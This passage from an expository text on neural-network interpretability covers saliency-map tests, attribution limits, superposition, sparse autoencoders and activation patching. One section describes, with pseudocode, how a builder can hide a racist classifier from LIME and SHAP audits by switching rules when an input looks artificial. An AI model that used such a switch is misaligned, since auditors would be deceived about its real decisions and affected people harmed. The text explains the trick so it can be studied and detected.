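When the network is trained, guided backpropagation doesn't reproduce the whole photograph, because the filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. But the map still hardly depends on the class. The researchers altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

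### Objections to the scrambling test

In a picture of a single digit, both a trained network and a random one may respond mainly to the digit because the image contains nothing else, so similar maps for the two networks may both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network should get it wrong. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting just the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in a random one. The plain gradient also passed.

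This result conflicts less with Nie's theory than it seems to. The baboon did not help to identify any class, so training could make the filters stop responding to it altogether. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights to some extent, but not that its map explains one class rather than another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how the maps are compared. A common measure, the structural similarity index, depends on whether pixels in the two maps vary together. Random noise doesn't vary together with anything, so a method that produced new noise every time would get an excellent score on the sanity check. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage over smooth ones.

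Binder and colleagues also pointed out that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so an accurate map will leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. When they covered the most highlighted regions with a blurred copy of the image and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

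These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they don't justify trusting guided backpropagation, whose maps changed little even when every layer was random. It may have done well in the covering test simply because its maps copy a photograph's sharpest edges. Those edges often show where the main object is, and covering the object lowers the score.

### Removing the pixels and retraining

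Covering pixels may lower a network's output even if those pixels were unimportant, because the network was not trained on pictures with holes in them. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the map was better at finding the informative pixels.

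A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered pictures being unlike those the first network was trained on.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. This was true on all three datasets (general objects, food and birds) and for every share of pixels from 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was no better. Two variants did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

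Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. A pixel may matter a great deal to the original network but be dispensable to the retrained one, which can learn to use a neighbouring pixel instead. The holes left by the removed pixels may also outline the object, and the retrained network could learn to recognise that outline.

The shape of the removed area turns out to matter as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, neither of which uses any information about the network. These were the accuracies after retraining:

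| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle scores very well on ROAR because a network can guess a missing pixel from those around it, but not a missing head. Song and colleagues then blurred real heat maps, and the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly reported that Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method until the researchers smoothed their maps too. Hooker's group had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so part of their lead may be due to the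 shape of the regions they remove. Blur doesn't obviously explain why the simpler methods did worse than scattered pixels.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes to an image that would alter its heat map without changing the predicted class. They used gradient steps, as in activation maximisation, but moved the pixels in the direction that changed the map most. One version lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another shifted the centre of the map, and a third moved the scores to an area the attacker chose. People could not tell the images apart, but the maps changed greatly for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP.

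A network that outputs the larger of two inputs shows how this can happen. For the input (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and for (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). The output is 1 both times, but all the importance has moved from one input to the other. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) switch in the same way. Shapley values barely change, because they give the larger input 0.505 and the smaller one 0.495.

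The gradient describes the slope correctly at both points. The map can still change because deep networks are made up of a huge number of such flat pieces, and a small step can cross from one to another. But if an invisible change can move the highlighted area, the map is a poor guide for a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy, whether the method or the network is at fault.

The builder of a model can deceive people more thoroughly. Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP feed to a model look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to hide a racist classifier:

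```
if the input looks like real data:  use the racist rule
otherwise:                          use a harmless rule
```

A second classifier, trained to distinguish real records from altered ones, chooses which rule to apply. Every real person gets the racist decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly test altered records, so they detect the harmless rule and report innocuous reasons. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on several real datasets, including COMPAS. The trick resembles the circuit that put the Mona Lisa into a network's visualisations. An auditor therefore can't rely on such scores if the company being audited built the model and knows which method the auditor will use. It is harder to fool an auditor who compares the model's decisions on real cases.

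### What the scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) proves that when an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, a positive attribution is not safe evidence that increasing a feature would increase the model's output. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. For example, suppose a bank uses one of these methods to explain why it rejected a loan application, and the credit score gets a positive attribution. The applicant cannot safely conclude that a higher score would raise the chance of approval.

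One input is enough to see why. Completeness then fixes the score as f(x) − f(baseline). Here are three functions with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Score at x = 1 | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|
| A: x | 1 | Output rises |
| B: 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| C: 2 − x | −1 | Output falls |

A and B have the same score but opposite behaviour, while B and C have opposite scores even though they are identical for every x above 0.5. The score depends on what the function does at the baseline, which can be far from the applicant and doesn't show the effect of the next small step. The same argument applies to functions with many inputs. If a function depends on only one of them, linearity lets us treat that input separately, and completeness again sets its score to the difference from the baseline. Someone can then choose any behaviour near x and still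 get any score they like by adjusting the function further away.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around x and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the ways under consideration near x and take whatever shape is needed elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

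"No better than random guessing" refers here to worst-case accuracy. Any rule that uses only the score to answer "rises" or "falls" has some probability of being right about the rising model least favourable to it, and some probability of being right about the least favourable falling model. The theorem shows that these two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin flip achieves 1/2 + 1/2, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. The theorem limits the accuracy that a rule can guarantee, but it does not establish that SHAP is wrong half the time on the networks people actually train.

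Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on ten networks for each of eight datasets. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, and at whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the researchers tested single pixels, and people usually read a heat map by region.

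Some narrower questions have reliable answers. The gradient always correctly gives the effect of a small enough change, as it does for A, B and C. In a linear model, all the methods work. For larger changes, one can run the network many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for ten inputs and a function whose steepness has a known limit, about 20,000 runs would detect a given sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Integrated gradients still do what they were designed to do, which is to divide the difference between the network's output and its output at a baseline among the inputs.

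*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when inputs are strongly correlated. If two models are equally accurate but one relies mainly on income and the other on savings, a ranking of inputs by importance can't be both faithful to each model and the same for both. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but the result no longer ranks income against savings.

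### Do the maps help people?

Heat maps work well when a network relies on an irrelevant feature in a fixed place, such as the tag on the horse photographs. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network on pictures with a marker added in one corner. The network got 98% of marked pictures right but only 63% of unmarked ones. On marked pictures, the gradient map peaked on the marker 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. The maps rarely peaked there for a network that had never seen the marker.

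Predicting what a network will do is harder. Leavitt and Morcos describe two experiments on this. In 2017 Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that heat maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. In 2020 Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps only weakly improved people's predictions for new images.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study in which people saw five examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output for seven new images. One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves using biased pictures, so people who relied on what they knew about dogs would predict its output badly. People's predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

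Many studies ask people for their opinions of heat maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. Such ratings are little use for judging whether a map is faithful to the model, since a crisp redrawing of the photograph might well get high marks.

Some evidence suggests that heat maps help experts, but it is weak. In a small study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who worked with a model and saw heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those who worked without the maps. If the maps made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time.

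A reliable warning would be most valuable in medicine. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested them there and at two others, in the United States and Vietnam. They examined 303,768 decisions per model. Grad-CAM pointed to the right place at most 57.5% of the time, while radiologists did so 88.8% of the time.

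The researchers also measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and added this measure to an error detector that already used the model's confidence. They scored the detector by how often it rated a wrong decision as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the measure never improved the score by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the link between concentration and correctness reversed from one hospital to another, so the addition made the detector worse at the new site.

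## Are single neurons the right units of explanation?

Heat maps score a network's inputs, so even a faithful one doesn't explain the layers between input and output. To explain those layers, researchers have to divide them into parts they can describe separately. Neurons are the obvious candidates, and the rotation test by Bau and colleagues suggested that training tends to align concepts with them. But many neurons have no single clear description, which led much of the field to look for other units in the early 2020s. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

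### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In*, a 2020 article proposing that researchers study networks neuron by neuron. Images optimised to excite it show cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that the cat and car features have nothing in common, as far as anyone can tell, and happened to end up on one neuron.

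A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is awkward to use in an explanation, because its activation alone doesn't show which of them is in the picture, and switching it off may affect how the network handles both.

A neuron can also seem to have one meaning when it doesn't. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in Google's language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of texts often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another collection had a different one. This happened partly because any collection covers only a small part of possible English. For example, a neuron that responded to lists would seem to respond to recipes in cookbooks and to league tables in sports pages. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion in combinations of neurons, so studying combinations instead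 of single neurons doesn't avoid the problem.

### Features as directions

The main alternative to neurons rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If a is the list of a layer's activations, then

a ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a fixed list of numbers, called the feature's direction, and each c measures how strongly that feature is present. A feature with its own neuron is the special case in which f has a 1 for that neuron and a 0 for every other neuron.

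Suppose a layer computes two numbers, which may be negative. A cat adds (1, 1) to them and a car adds (1, −1). The first number goes up for both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic. But half the sum of the two numbers gives the amount of cat, and half the difference gives the amount of car. The layer keeps the two features separate, and they look mixed only when each number is read on its own. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways in which neurons can have several meanings even when the network has enough neurons for its features. The other two are features that the network represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations that contain no separate features.

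The best-known evidence for the hypothesis predates transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the lists of numbers a small network had learned for words roughly obeyed "king − man + woman = queen". There are also apparent exceptions. In 2024 Josh Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and describing a position on a circle takes two numbers. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that such exceptions matter little, since most methods would need few changes if some features had several dimensions. The methods do need linearity, meaning that representations add up and scale as in the formula.

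### Three features in two dimensions

The hypothesis puts no obvious limit on the number of directions, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked what happens when a network has more features than neurons. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx
y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W holds the learned weights, Wᵀ is the same weights used in reverse, and b holds the biases.

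With three features and only two numbers, the network can place the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network reads a feature back by multiplying h by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. Doing this with a direction and itself gives 1, and with a direction and either of the others gives −1/2. The biases can stay at zero.

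| Features present | Read back before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one of the three features is present, it interferes negatively with the other two, and ReLU removes the interference. When two are present, the network outputs the correct two at half their strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the output is zero.

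The overlapping scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, because the error is 1/2 when two are present and 3 when all three are. A network that uses one number for each of two features and doesn't represent the third has an average error of p. Overlapping is slightly worse when features are present half the time (0.56 against 0.5), but when they are present 1% of the time, its error is about 66 times smaller.

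In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to represent five features of differing importance using only two numbers. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon interfere positively, by about 0.31, so ReLU removes the interference only if a negative bias first pushes it below zero. That bias also weakens the signal from the feature that is present.

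In a large network, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so an enormous number of directions can be nearly perpendicular. Any given sentence also involves only a small fraction of what a language model represents. These are good reasons to expect superposition, and if features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, and a toy network can only show that training can produce superposition.

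### Learning a dictionary

If features overlap in this way, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what they are or how many there are. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which takes a layer's activations a, computes a longer list z, and tries to rebuild a from it:

z = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)
â = W_d z + b_d
loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active item, so training favours descriptions that use few of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of W_d is one item in the dictionary, a direction that should correspond to a feature. Researchers usually fix the length of the columns, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making z tiny and the columns huge.

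Anthropic (2023) started from the view that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the 512 neurons in a single-layer transformer, and studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features that it learned. One feature responded to Arabic script, whereas the most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. On a 14-point scale of how well a description fitted, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

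In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, training dictionaries of up to 34 million items on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they forced the item to a high value, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is much better evidence than a list of the examples that activate an item most strongly, because it shows that the item affects what the model does. OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million items for GPT-4 in the same year.

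Careful comparisons of sparse autoencoder features with neurons came late. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) noted that nobody had measured how the activations for different concepts are distributed in sparse autoencoders and in the models they are trained on. They proposed a score for how well a unit's activations separate one concept from another.

### What the dictionaries missed

Some of the autoencoder's reconstruction error comes from its loss, which penalises active items and so shrinks their estimated strengths. If one item with a true strength of 1 is present, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by allowing a fixed number of active items instead of penalising them, but they still don't reconstruct the activations exactly.

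To see how much the error matters, researchers replace a layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and run the rest of the model. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct next token). Suppose it is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 if the layer is deleted, and is 2.4 with the autoencoder in place. A common score, "loss recovered", is then (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95%, although the 0.4 rise in loss means that the model typically gives the correct token only two thirds of its former probability.

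*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) converted such losses into computing power. A model with one of the best sparse autoencoders inserted at one layer usually predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how items in different layers interact requires inserting several autoencoders, which could make the predictions even worse. Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper, basically agreed and called the scores based on deleting a layer misleadingly large. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, but warned that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well.

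A dictionary can also reconstruct the activations perfectly and still contain the wrong items. In the example with three directions, features 1 and 2 together produce the activations (1/2, √3/2). A dictionary with the three original items needs two active items to describe this, for a penalty of 2λ. A fourth item pointing straight at (1/2, √3/2) would reduce the penalty to λ. If feature 1 is "red" and feature 2 is "square", and the two often occur together, the penalty favours adding an item for "red square", even though the network stores only "red" and "square".

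Experiments in 2025 showed that real dictionaries vary a good deal. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights, and just 30% of the items were shared. In NETtalk, neurons had differed between networks that learned the same task, but here the network was the same and only the autoencoder had changed. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that a larger dictionary often splits an item into finer ones, and that a second autoencoder can break an item up, for example "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is not obvious which of these levels of detail, if any, the network itself uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that sparse autoencoders can even produce plausible items from networks with random weights.

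In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple classifier trained on raw activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from dictionary items, particularly for kinds of request absent from the training data. It also gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure whether a method helps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models into parts to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

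### Was the early evidence misread?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped find the cat-and-car neuron, changed his mind about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for what he and Olah had seen in InceptionV1. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

The strongest early example was a circuit rather than a neuron. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this for superposition. They thought that storing the car feature in dog neurons let the network use fewer neurons, and that later layers would separate the two. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, so there was no hidden car feature to recover. He says he never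 saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He thinks it was ordinary composition, in which a network combines simpler features into new ones. An earlier Anthropic note had already distinguished composition from superposition, which people conflate when they talk about "distributed representations".

Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. If so, a plain V should excite the neuron, and a car photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. Without such a test, the explanation is a little too easy, since people can find something in common between almost any two pictures.

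Cammarata blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on its design and says weak tools made the problem worse. The researchers who first studied the layer could interpret almost none of its neurons. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that a small network combines unrelated things in the same neuron.

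This conflicts with experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found newer image networks no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Part of the difference may be that Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from whole networks, while Cammarata's figure is for one layer. Repeating their experiment on Cammarata's retrained network, with participants who have no stake in the answer, would help resolve the conflict.

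### Describing neurons in language models

Neurons in language models had looked even less promising as units of explanation. In 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token, and it wrote a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure.

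A low score can mean that the neuron has no single clear meaning or that the description is bad. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that a neuron often needs more than one description. It uses several cooperating AI agents to separate a neuron's different meanings, and it revises the descriptions over several rounds by checking them against the real activations. On three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

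Neurons in current language models also have a more complicated structure than those in the earlier examples. Each computes two weighted sums, g and u, and multiplies them after putting g through a smooth relative of ReLU:

activation = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

When g is −4, SiLU(g) is about −0.07 and the neuron is almost off. When g is 4, SiLU(g) is about 3.9, so the activation is 7.9 if u is 2 and −7.9 if u is −2. A neuron's activation can therefore be positive or negative, and the neuron can respond to different things with each sign.

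In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. One neuron first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the remaining polysemanticity. A rater who saw only the finished neuron might have counted two unrelated meanings. The tools also introduce errors. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analysed only the preceding words, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

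### Two tests on language models

A month later, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the correct token would typically lose about 6% of its probability. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

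Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons drove them and which used the result, rather than by whether the texts looked alike. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare role related to tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text. That test is easy. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so describing a Colorado neuron as vaguely as "American places" would work nearly as well. Stronger evidence comes from replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired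 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, a version of activation maximisation that produces readable sentences.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied how neurons affect the rest of the model. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that all the layers read from and add to. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password cracking and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the answers are the program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when this neuron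 fires doesn't mention John.

So a neuron with unrelated causes may still have one effect. The list it adds is always the same apart from its size and sign, but that list could itself combine unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

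### Readable neurons, and a great many of them

Critics have mostly questioned how far the results extend, rather than the findings about individual neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the descriptions apply to gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi made the same point, which matters because people most need an explanation when the input is unfamiliar.

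Another objection is that larger models can need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the deletion test on 23 open models, each time allowing the loss to rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

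| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own figure is also less impressive if it includes the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The model then kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent neatness came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. A complete explanation of how a large model processes one token would therefore still be extremely long, even if each line were clear, though these results don't show that the neurons are polysemantic.

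Sparse autoencoders still need fewer units to describe a layer. The largest Gemma model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described a layer with fewer than 300 active items per token on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise to the computation. This is plausible given how many neurons share the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers per token, which the attention layers also use. No ReLU or similar function acts on the individual numbers in the stream, so there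 is little reason for features to line up with them. Finding out what the stream contains at some point in the model still requires a dictionary, or adding up the contributions of everything that has written to it.

Single neurons may be enough for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons using their descriptions and effects, with no further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods.

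*Media Monitor* reports that three researchers outside Goodfire gave MIT Technology Review their opinions of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. They were speaking in October, and "hunch" is too harsh for the measurements that came out in November. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. It is hard to say what a percentage of understanding means, but the new results don't resolve Hilton's complaint. Both hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network have perfect descriptions, yet nobody could work out the network's answers from them without also knowing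 how the output combines the two. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

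## Can a computation be traced from input to output?

To explain an answer, researchers need to know what each neuron does and which parts of the network affected which others on the way to the output. A circuit is a connected set of parts that together carry out some behaviour. Its nodes can be neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder or larger components, and its edges are the connections through which one node affects another. Sawant and Krejčí describe the search for circuits as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess by interfering with the network while it runs. If the test fails, they divide the network differently or revise the guess, then try again.

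### Patching one run into another

The simplest way to interfere with a computation is ablation, which means deleting an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry several pieces of information at once, including that the text is English, that it is about the Colosseum and that it states a location. Deleting an activation may spoil the answer if it carried any of these, so ablation doesn't show which one mattered. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with one from a run on a prompt that differs in one respect. "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and an Italian version changes only the language.

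Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe a browser tool that lets people with no background in machine learning do this themselves. One of their examples goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and save its internal state at every layer and token.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the state at one token with the state saved at "Tower".
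4. Read the new prediction, which is "Paris".

The tool also translates the saved states into words by applying the model's final step to them early, a technique called the logit lens. For the layer-20 state at "Tower", "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. The ranking shows only that the information was present, while the patch shows that later layers can use it to determine the city in the output. Neither explains how the earlier layers derived "Paris" from "Eiffel Tower", so researchers repeat the patch at many layers and tokens to narrow down where each step happens.

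Patching finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country the person leads. Patching can find the parts that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or help produce a country name as the answer, because these do the same thing in both runs.

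The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer, as either problem was enough for the first bank to reject the loan applicant. Copying an activation from the wrong run into one part of the right run changes nothing, because the other part still works. Copying an activation from the right run into either part of the wrong run restores the answer. If the answer needs both parts, the first kind of patch breaks the answer and the second doesn't restore it.

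### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that starts with Mary and John going to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, here Mary, a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Each attention layer of a transformer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own weights. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and the circuit they traced includes 26 of these 144.

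The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. An ordinary patch can affect everything after it, so they used path patching, which changes the output of a head for only one chosen later part of the model. The main heads they found work in three steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. At the end of the sentence, others use this information to steer attention away from John. The last group, which the researchers called name movers, then attends to Mary and copies her name to the output.

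Two of the other heads make the model less likely to give the right name, perhaps to keep it from being overconfident. Others do little until the name movers are ablated, and then take over their job, so ablation makes the name movers look less important than they are. The circuit also failed the hardest of the researchers' own tests. It leaves out what the layers of neurons do, although the model can't complete the task when all but the first are ablated.

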